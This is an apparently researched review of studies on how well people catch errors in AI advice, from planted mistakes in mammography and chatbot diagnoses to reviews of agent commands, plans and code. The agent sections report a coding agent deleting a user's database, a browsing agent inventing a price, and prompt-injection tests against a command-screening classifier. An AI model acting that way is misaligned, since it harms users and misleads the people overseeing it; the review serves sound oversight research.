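Medical researchers have run many experiments in which they plant errors in AI advice to see whether doctors follow it. In one of the best known, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is, which helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a rating that the researchers had chosen themselves but presented as the output of an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

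| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have scored 70 per cent. Only the five most experienced radiologists did better, by about one percentage point. They averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

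*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. But Dratsch and colleagues compared readings with wrong suggestions to readings with right ones, not to unaided readings. The fall from 80 to 20 per cent therefore reflects both the harm from wrong suggestions and the help from right ones.

### Missing marks and false marks

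A later experiment, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the English breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. Sánchez reports that the readers caught a median of 71 per cent of the cancers the AI failed to mark when they worked without it, and 39 per cent when they worked with it. The prompts changed where the readers looked only when the AI was wrong.

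False marks did much less damage. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the readers spent less time looking when the AI marked something harmless, but still recognised most healthy mammograms as healthy.

False AI marks may mislead inexperienced readers more than experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 when they read the same scans without the AI's marks. Very experienced readers rated the scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks.

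Both experiments are small, but together they suggest that experience protects doctors better against false marks than against missing ones. A plausible reason is that doctors can examine and reject a false mark but have no prompt to look again when a mark is missing. A test that plants only false marks could therefore overstate how well experienced reviewers catch AI errors.

### Trained physicians and a chatbot's errors

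A chatbot's diagnosis comes with reasons, so it takes a doctor longer to check than a mark on a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested whether physicians notice when such a diagnosis is wrong. The 44 participants worked in Pakistan and had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which taught them to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o alongside their usual resources.

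The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to see the model's original recommendations and the other half to see recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know the group assignments scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Original recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
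|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of the errors, because half of the second group's cases contained none. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the altered ones was twice as large, or about 28 points. Only about 70 per cent of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who did was probably larger still. GPT-4o's age hardly weakens the result, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

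Sánchez points out that every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. Untrained physicians might have done even worse, so the trial doesn't show that training is useless. It does show that a certificate from such a course is not enough evidence that a physician will catch an AI's errors.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) raise a different objection, that the trial shows the effect of wrong information in general, not automation bias. A wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may also mislead a physician, even though no automation is involved.

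A control group could help separate automation bias from the effect of wrong information by receiving the same wrong recommendations, word for word, attributed to a human colleague. If these physicians did better than those who believed the advice came from an AI, the difference would measure automation bias, and if they did as badly, the cause would be the wrong information. Another group, given no recommendations, would show how much of the 14-point gap arose because the trial's comparison group received more good advice, having seen the model's original answers to all six cases.

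An older experiment, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), did vary whether advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. Radiologists and doctors from internal and emergency medicine reviewed X-rays with accurate or inaccurate advice. The radiologists performed about 40 per cent better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other doctors about 38 per cent better. The label made no significant difference to either group.

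This supports Zwaan and colleagues, though not conclusively. A later study with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), gave physicians only correct advice. They were more accurate when they thought the advice came from an AI, so the label may matter in some circumstances. Neither experiment used a chatbot, whose fluent explanations could have their own effect.

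The objection makes little difference to measurements of oversight, because if a physician accepts a wrong diagnosis, it reaches the patient whatever the psychological cause. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy, since teaching physicians to be wary of machines would help only with the part of the problem that is specific to machines.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

One popular remedy, cognitive forcing, makes doctors commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested it with an AI that became steadily worse. The paper describes its 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant read that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, then classified 40 recorded heart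 sounds as normal or abnormal.

The AI answered correctly for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The others answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

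The participants' final answers were right 81 per cent of the time in the first block and 58 per cent in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so a correct answer there meant rejecting the AI's. Participants therefore caught 58 per cent of the AI's errors in that block. However, the answers they gave before seeing the AI's did not get significantly worse from block to block.

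Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. The participants missed the first standard when the AI was good, since they would have scored 90 per cent by copying it. They missed the second in the other three blocks, where they would have done better without the AI.

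Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not help participants catch its errors. In the last block, those who answered first caught 52 per cent of the errors, while those who saw the AI's answer first caught 65 per cent, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. With 24 people in each group, the 95 per cent interval for this 12.5-point difference runs from about −2 to 27 points. This is weak evidence that answering first does harm, and any benefit in that block was probably small.

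Only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI was failing, and 18 did when the researchers asked whether the system had changed. A decline in accuracy is hard to notice. Suppose a doctor is right 80 per cent of the time on her own and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the two disagree on 26 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9). If its accuracy falls to 60 per cent, they disagree on 44 per cent. Over ten recordings, the doctor would see four or five disagreements instead of two or three, without being told who was right.

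When the AI is always wrong, the same doctor would disagree with it on eight recordings out of ten, and ought to notice. But the participants seem to have doubted their own judgment instead of the AI's. Among those who answered first, confidence in their unaided answers fell across the blocks, although the answers were no worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96 per cent caused this self-doubt.

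A hospital can more easily notice a decline, because it can compare many outputs with patients' later outcomes. Sánchez describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. Doctors who saw one alert at a time could not have worked out how often the model was wrong. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false.

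Other evidence favours having people answer before they see the AI's advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2026) in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Those who saw the AI's answer before giving their own deferred to it more. This was true even of the physicians, particularly when the AI also explained its answer before they gave theirs.

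The two findings are compatible. Doctors who defer to an AI follow its good advice as well as its bad advice, so deferring less doesn't necessarily mean making fewer mistakes. In the skin experiment, the physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation. The AI in the heart-sound experiment gave only the word "normal" or "abnormal", without reasons, so the order may have mattered less there. It seems that seeing an AI's answer first can make doctors more deferential, but whether asking them to answer first makes them catch more errors is still an open question.

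Some screening programmes keep the AI's result from doctors until they have finished their own reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so a low score could not discourage them from looking for signs of cancer. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, the case went to a conference for a joint decision even if neither radiologist had selected it. This worked better than reading by two radiologists without AI.

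### Explanations, nudges and drafts

Explanations are another common remedy that should help doctors see where the AI went wrong, but the results so far are disappointing. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment by Jabbour's team in which systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7 per cent. When the AI explained these predictions, accuracy was 63.9 per cent, not a significant improvement.

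Laypeople in the skin experiment fared worse. Explanations raised their accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 per cent when it was wrong. Columbia DBMI quotes Xu as saying that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, but for less experienced people it may become part of what convinces them.

Qazi's group tested a behavioural nudge on 72 physicians in 2026. A nudge, like a warning about automation bias, has to be judged by how physicians respond to both sound and flawed AI advice.

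Catching an error is harder to define when AI drafts text. Schlicker and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) of AI in messages between patients and primary care doctors as earlier evidence that doctors may not reliably correct erroneous AI output. A doctor may improve a draft's tone but leave a wrong dose in place, so the share of drafts that doctors edit is a poor measure of oversight. A better measure is how many deliberately planted, specific errors, including omissions, remain in the message the doctor sends or the clinical note she signs.

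### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest trial supports giving radiologists AI, although the evidence so far might suggest that hospitals should keep it away from them. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with AI support or to the European standard of reading by two radiologists. The AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

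Two years of follow-up provided the ground truth. Any breast cancer diagnosed during that time in a woman whose screening had found nothing counted as an interval cancer, meaning one that screening had missed. The counts of cancers and women come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
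|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interim analysis had already shown that the radiologists' reading workload was 44 per cent lower with AI support. They also found more cancers without raising more false alarms.

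The 76 additional cancers found by screening with AI are a somewhat less impressive gain than they appear, because there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years otherwise. Some would have grown and been found at a later screening, and finding those early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, and detecting such cancers is called overdiagnosis. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

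These additional cancers also raise the detection rate, because they count both as cancers found and as cancers that existed. If the AI group had the same total as the other group, 355 cancers, and still had 82 interval cancers, its detection rate would have been 77 per cent. The fall in interval cancers could also be due to chance. Their rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This was enough to show that the rate with AI was not more than 20 per cent higher, which was the study's aim.

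A more basic limit is that the trial cannot show how much the radiologists contributed by correcting the AI. It compared radiologists who had AI support with radiologists who did not, and had no group in which the AI worked alone. An interval cancer in the AI group could be one that the AI scored as low-risk and the radiologist also missed, or one that the AI marked and the radiologist dismissed. The overall detection rate is the same either way. A hospital could cite the trial as evidence that this way of screening works well, but not that its radiologists catch the AI's mistakes.

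### Why results improve while errors get through

The Swedish results do not contradict the experiments with planted errors. Suppose an AI is right in a share a of cases. When it is right, it raises a doctor's accuracy by G points compared with working alone, and when it is wrong, it lowers it by L points. The average change is

aG − (1 − a)L,

which is positive whenever a is greater than L/(G + L).

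If the reported changes for laypeople in the skin experiment are percentage points, G is 13 and L is 21. Laypeople then gain on average if the AI is right more than 21/34, or about 62 per cent, of the time. With an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, they gain 9.6 points on average, although they do 21 points worse in the 10 per cent of cases where the AI is wrong.

Taib and colleagues measured a drop in detection from 71 to 39 per cent on cancers that the AI failed to mark. If an AI fails to mark one cancer in ten, that 32-point drop lowers overall detection by 3.2 points. A gain of about 3.6 points on the other nine tenths would make up for it. Radiologists can therefore be strongly influenced by an AI's omissions and still find more cancers with it than without it.

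*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) gives good reason to expect such gains in mammography. It tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from the British health service. The system alone found 54.1 per cent of cancers, compared with 43.7 per cent for the first radiologist, but raised slightly more false alarms (5.7 against 4.8 per cent). It also detected a quarter of the interval cancers. The 39-month follow-up helps to explain why these detection rates are much lower than those in the Swedish trial.

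The Swedish programme also used the AI to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram. Mammograms with the highest risk score went to two radiologists and all others to one. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026), a Norwegian study, found that the version of the software used in the Swedish trial gave that score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had detected and to 45 per cent of interval cancers. Most cancers therefore still had two readers, while the radiologists saved time on mammograms that were very probably normal. Assigning readers this way improves results even if nobody corrects the AI.

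People can benefit from AI even if they cannot tell its good advice from its bad. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), medical students' overall diagnostic accuracy rose after they used AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26, and did not change for the other 94. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than the rest did, so a high rating did not indicate whether the AI had helped.

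A good AI does not guarantee a gain either. Sánchez describes a 2024 trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on difficult written cases, and those without it scored 74 per cent. The model alone scored 92 per cent. In the formula, a was high but G was close to zero. Nobody measured the cause, but the researchers suggested that physicians may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

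An average gain can also hide harm to some patients. A woman whose cancer the AI leaves unmarked may be worse off than under standard reading, even if the programme finds more cancers overall. She would benefit if reviewers caught more of the cancers the AI misses, but the average does not show how many more they could catch.

### What inflated error rates can and cannot show

Experimenters include far more errors than doctors would meet in practice, because realistic error rates would leave almost nothing to analyse. The suggestions were wrong in 30 per cent of the main set of mammograms, and the AI's answers were wrong in half of the altered set of written cases and half of the heart sounds. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, 22 physicians faced three altered cases each, for a total of 66 chances to catch an error. If 2 per cent of recommendations had been wrong, all 44 physicians together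 would have met about five errors.

Experiments with inflated AI error rates can show that doctors can be misled, and can compare conditions, such as whether doctors have more or less experience or answer before or after the AI. They do not show how much harm AI errors cause in practice, because that depends on how common the errors are. If a wrong recommendation lowers a physician's score by 28 points, the average loss is 14 points when half of the recommendations are wrong and 1.4 points when 5 per cent are. The net effect also depends on how much the correct recommendations help.

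Doctors' catch rate in practice may be higher or lower than in an experiment. They would probably catch fewer errors when errors are rare, because of the prevalence effect, and they may be tired and short of time. But they can also examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and they know that a mistake could harm a real person. Nobody knows the combined effect of these influences, so no simple correction can convert an experimental catch rate into a real one.

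A single session also can't show how months of working with AI affect doctors. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The study compared only two periods, so a change in the patients or the season could explain the drop. If doctors do lose skill in this way, a catch rate measured when a hospital installs an AI system may overstate how much they catch a year later, and the hospital would need to repeat the test as its doctors get used to the system.

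## Experiments on code review and the approval of agent actions

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's proposed change, comments on its faults and decides whether to accept it. Experimenters can plant a defect in a change and prove the defect exists by running the code, so ground truth is easier to establish than in medicine. AI agents have added another kind of check, in which a person approves or refuses a single action, such as a command that deletes files, before the agent carries it out.

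### What reviewers are looking for

An experiment from before coding agents became widespread shows how much reviewers' catch rate depends on what they think their job is. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people, most of them experienced developers, 160 lines of Java code to review. The code registered website users and had two security flaws. It wrote the user's password to a log file in plain text after certain database errors, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

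The researchers gave one group no special instructions and asked three other groups to look for security problems. Of those three, one also received a general checklist with 22 items, and another received a seven-item checklist tailored to the change. Both checklists included items that pointed to the two flaws.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
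| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The last figure is 28 of 41 reviewers, which the paper misprints as 61 per cent.) Across both flaws, reviewers caught 12 per cent without the security instruction and 54 per cent with it. Braz and colleagues describe instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the catch rate was about four and a half times as high. The checklists made no significant difference.

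Several uninstructed reviewers said they had focused on other things, such as readability, and three did not think finding such a flaw was their responsibility. The only one who found the logged password worked at a bank that warns its staff about this kind of leak.

Every participant saw the same flawed code, so the experiment could not measure a false alarm rate. The instruction may have helped people recognise flaws, or it may only have made them more inclined to complain. Either way, testing reviewers after telling them what type of error to look for will overstate how often they catch that type in ordinary work, where nobody tells them.

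### Judging what an AI has written

More recent work has tested programmers on real AI mistakes. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) studied assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a program's result lacks a required property. Some researchers hope people can check a short assertion instead of reading the whole program.

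In one example, a function reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. An AI-written assertion for it compares only numbers with different values. If the same number appears twice, the distance between the two copies is zero, but the assertion skips that pair and may reject a correct result.

The 86 participants, all Python programmers, each judged ten assertions, half of them wrong. They caught 49 per cent of the incorrect assertions and wrongly rejected 26 per cent of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6 and a criterion of about 0.3. They were equally confident about both kinds, at about 4 out of 5. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions, and newer models' mistakes could be easier or harder to spot.

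Explanations in plain English did not help overall. Participants who saw an inaccurate or incomplete explanation judged assertions less accurately than those who saw an exact one, and were more confident (4.25) than those who saw no explanation (3.99). Doctors in the experiments on AI advice also gained little from explanations.

Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code seems to change how long they look at it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, with some passages labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool. Participants spent up to 60 per cent longer on the more complex passages when these were labelled as AI-written, but the length of their eye movements, a sign of how closely people read, stayed about the same. The code contained planted faults, but the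 researchers did not measure who found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped reviewers find any.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic tested the approval of agent actions before it changed a default setting in Claude Code in August 2026. Under the old default, the agent asked the user for permission before many of its actions. Under the new default, auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

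A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it called a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which could do no damage even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent across 1,053 commands (95 per cent interval about 12 to 16 per cent). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

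Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate did not change. The testers may have become tired or got used to approving. They may also have learned from dozens of harmless prompts that danger was rare, which would raise their threshold for refusing, as the prevalence effect predicts. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised the position of the dangerous prompt. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others from the start, for example by clicking faster.

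### What people add to the classifier

Testers refused six commands that the classifier allowed, and the classifier blocked 800 that testers approved. By subtraction from the totals, both caught 143 − 6 = 137 commands, and neither caught 1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6 = 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
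| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 14.6 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked (137 of 937) but only 5.2 per cent of those it missed (6 of 116, with an interval from about 2 to 11 per cent). If the two checks had been independent, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands were probably hard for both the testers and the classifier to recognise as harmful.

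Together they caught 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the classifier alone. In general, two checks catch a share

A + (1 − A)h,

where A is the catch rate of the first check and h is the catch rate of the second on what the first one misses. Someone who knows only the second check's overall catch rate may be tempted to use that for h. Here the error would be small, giving 90.5 per cent instead of 89.6, because the testers caught so little anyway. With better reviewers it could be large. Suppose people catch 90 per cent of all dangerous commands but only half of those that this classifier misses. Multiplying the two miss rates would suggest that 1.1 per cent get through, when the true figure is 5.5 per cent.

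Human and automated checks also overlap in code review, though people contribute more there. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a test from 1,000 real bugs in public software projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was accepted and missed the other half, which were found later. The best AI reviewer, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6 per cent of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2 per cent of those they had missed, counting only its top five comments on each change.

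The AI alone caught 71.9 per cent of the bugs, and people and AI together caught 82.1 per cent. People had caught 102 (36 per cent) of the 281 bugs that the AI missed. The researchers built the test so that people had caught half of the bugs, which affects this share but not the odds ratio. The odds ratio is the number that both checks caught times the number that neither caught, divided by the product of the numbers that only the first and only the second caught. A value of 1 means that the checks are independent. The ratio is 2.2 for the bugs (interval 1.6 to 2.9) and 3.1 for the dangerous commands (1.4 to 7.3).

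The overlap appears similar in these samples, and the main difference is that code reviewers caught far more than people who clicked through prompts. The reviewers were also better than the AI at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, while the AI was better at finding severe bugs. The test leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet, so it cannot measure how many flaws both the reviewers and the AI miss.

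### Objections to the experiment

The testers were not working on their own projects, and someone whose own database is at risk would probably read a command more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. The 13.6 per cent figure could therefore be too low or too high for real users.

Each tester also saw only one dangerous prompt. This helps in estimating the whole group's rate of noticing, because no one person's habits are counted many times. But it doesn't show whether one person in seven is reliably careful or everyone has a one in seven chance of noticing. Choosing better reviewers could help only in the first case.

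A more serious gap is that Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier. In real use, people refuse 3 per cent of permission prompts. If the testers had refused harmless commands at the same rate, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5, meaning that they could recognise danger to some extent but needed strong evidence before refusing. This is only an illustration, because the 3 per cent figure comes from different people doing different work.

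*Shall We Approve?* (2026) uses a design that could supply the missing false alarm rate. It tests Caper, an automated approval system that runs each command in a sealed environment, monitors the effects and undoes them if it blocks the command. Each dangerous task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Caper blocked 1.0 per cent of the safe versions. If an experimenter gave half the testers the dangerous version and the other half the safe one, the false alarm rate would be the share of the second half who refused.

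Anthropic was also justifying a change to its own product, and it had built the classifier that performed better. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog the next day that he readily believed auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything. But he pointed out that 11 per cent of the harmful actions would still get through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

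Those claims rest on a test by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. But with all permission checks switched off, the average success rate against those models was still 0.09 per cent, or fewer than one success per 720 attempts. The test is therefore good evidence that the models themselves resist such attacks, but it shows almost nothing about how much protection the classifier adds.

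In a two-week exercise, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier further by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the classifier, its miss rate across the full set fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Apollo had kept some of the attacks secret, and the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had used.

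These objections do not make routine approval an effective safeguard. Even if real users caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still let about six in ten through. The experiment is much weaker evidence about a person who examines a few important commands on a system she knows well. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, but it gives no catch rate for such reviews.

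### What happens in real sessions

People's settings are more informative about real use than the 97 per cent approval rate. By June 2026, 5 per cent of those who used Claude Code from the command line had set it to run any command without asking, and another 43 per cent had set rules with nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

In sessions without prompts, a dangerous command may never reach a person who could stop it. Suppose users caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands when prompted, as the testers did, but saw no prompts in a quarter of sessions. If dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions, users would catch about 10 per cent of them overall.

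Anthropic also compared harm in the two modes, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from accounts whose owners let the company use their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

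This comparison is less convincing than the experiment because it leaves out sessions the system did not flag. The post also does not give the number of flagged sessions in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the system flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones, making auto mode slightly worse. If the system had flagged equal numbers in each mode, auto mode would be much better.

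Users also chose their own mode. Those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier, or they may have been less experienced. Assigning the mode at random and grading a random sample of all sessions would remove both problems, although serious harm may be so rare that the sample would have to be very large.

### Commands, plans and finished work

Users reject 3 per cent of permission prompts but 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. The most likely explanation is that plans are easier to judge. A plan describes what the agent is trying to do, arrives before the work starts, and replaces dozens of interruptions with one decision. An organisation that wants its staff to think about what they approve might therefore do better to ask them to review plans instead of permission prompts.

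But the 39 per cent rejection rate doesn't show what share of flawed plans users caught. Users may reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds or want a different style, and plans may be flawed more often than commands. A sound plan can also go wrong when the agent carries it out. Alexey Grigorev's plan to delete duplicate infrastructure was reasonable, but he lost his database because the agent had replaced the file that defined what it would delete.

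Small studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) suggest that a reasonable-looking plan can even hide such errors. Participants checked the work of a web-browsing agent. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six of 12 attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and made one up. Only three of the six participants in those attempts noticed, although the agent listed its actions on the screen.

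In the next study, 12 people judged finished answers using one of three summaries. They recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a short text linked to its sources, and 65 per cent with a list of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process had seemed reasonable. The ranking is tentative because the tasks differed between the summaries and people made only about two dozen judgments of wrong answers with each.

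The researchers then built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new interface and tested it on 12 other people. Accuracy rose from 73 to 77 per cent, or two more correct judgments out of 48. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. The green ticks beside each requirement may have reassured them even when the agent had wrongly marked a requirement as met.

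How often to check is a separate choice from what to check. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes the trade-off as one of time. Checking every step is slow, while checking only at the end means that the user may have to trace an early mistake and redo everything after it. A simplified version of this trade-off has a solution. Let k be the time one check takes, r the time needed to redo a step, e the chance of an error at each step, and m the number of steps between checks. Checking costs k/m per step. An error occurs in a block of m steps with a probability of about em and on average spoils half the block, so redoing the work costs about erm/2 per step. The total is lowest when

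m = √(2k/(er)).

If a check takes 30 seconds and redoing a step takes 60, the user should check every ten steps when 1 per cent of steps go wrong, and about every 32 steps when only 0.1 per cent do. This fits the finding that users were happy to check less often when the agent was accurate.

The formula assumes that every check catches every error and that the user can undo the damage. Neither assumption holds for a command that deletes a live database. Such commands have to be checked before they run, so the timing of checks matters more than their frequency. It would make sense for people to approve plans and the few irreversible commands, and for automated checks to cover routine commands. An organisation could test this arrangement by planting errors in both plans and commands and measuring the catch rate for each.

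Programmers may also be paying more attention to finished changes. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of accepted agent-written changes that no person had reviewed fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 to about 14 per cent in early 2026. However, they warn that other trends in their data reverse under equally reasonable definitions.

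### Reviewers with an AI critic

An AI that points out problems might help reviewers who miss half of the flaws in code. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) with 29 developers and 72 reviews. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, from duplicated code to a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16. Developers worked alone in a third of the reviews and started from a review by GPT-4 in another third.

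Developers found a median of 50 per cent of the planted problems both when they worked alone and when they were given GPT-4's review. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42 per cent of the problems on average. If developers had searched as well as they did alone and added their findings to GPT-4's, they would have reached about 71 per cent (1 − 0.5 × 0.58), assuming that they and GPT-4 missed problems independently. Instead, they kept 89 per cent of the points in GPT-4's reviews and looked mostly at the lines it had mentioned. They reported more problems in total with GPT-4's reviews, but the extra ones were minor, and they saved no time.

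In the remaining reviews, the researchers gave developers a list of all the planted problems to start from and presented it as the work of an AI. Developers usually kept the whole list. Since nothing on it was false, this doesn't show whether they would have rejected bad advice.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had better results with a stronger critic, CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 they trained to find faults in AI-written code. CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than paid reviewers did, though the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

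Reviewers wrote more thorough critiques when they started from CriticGPT's comments than when they worked alone, but they also included more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. Compared with CriticGPT alone, reviewers using it found about as many real problems and made fewer false claims. Their main contribution was therefore to remove some of CriticGPT's mistakes.

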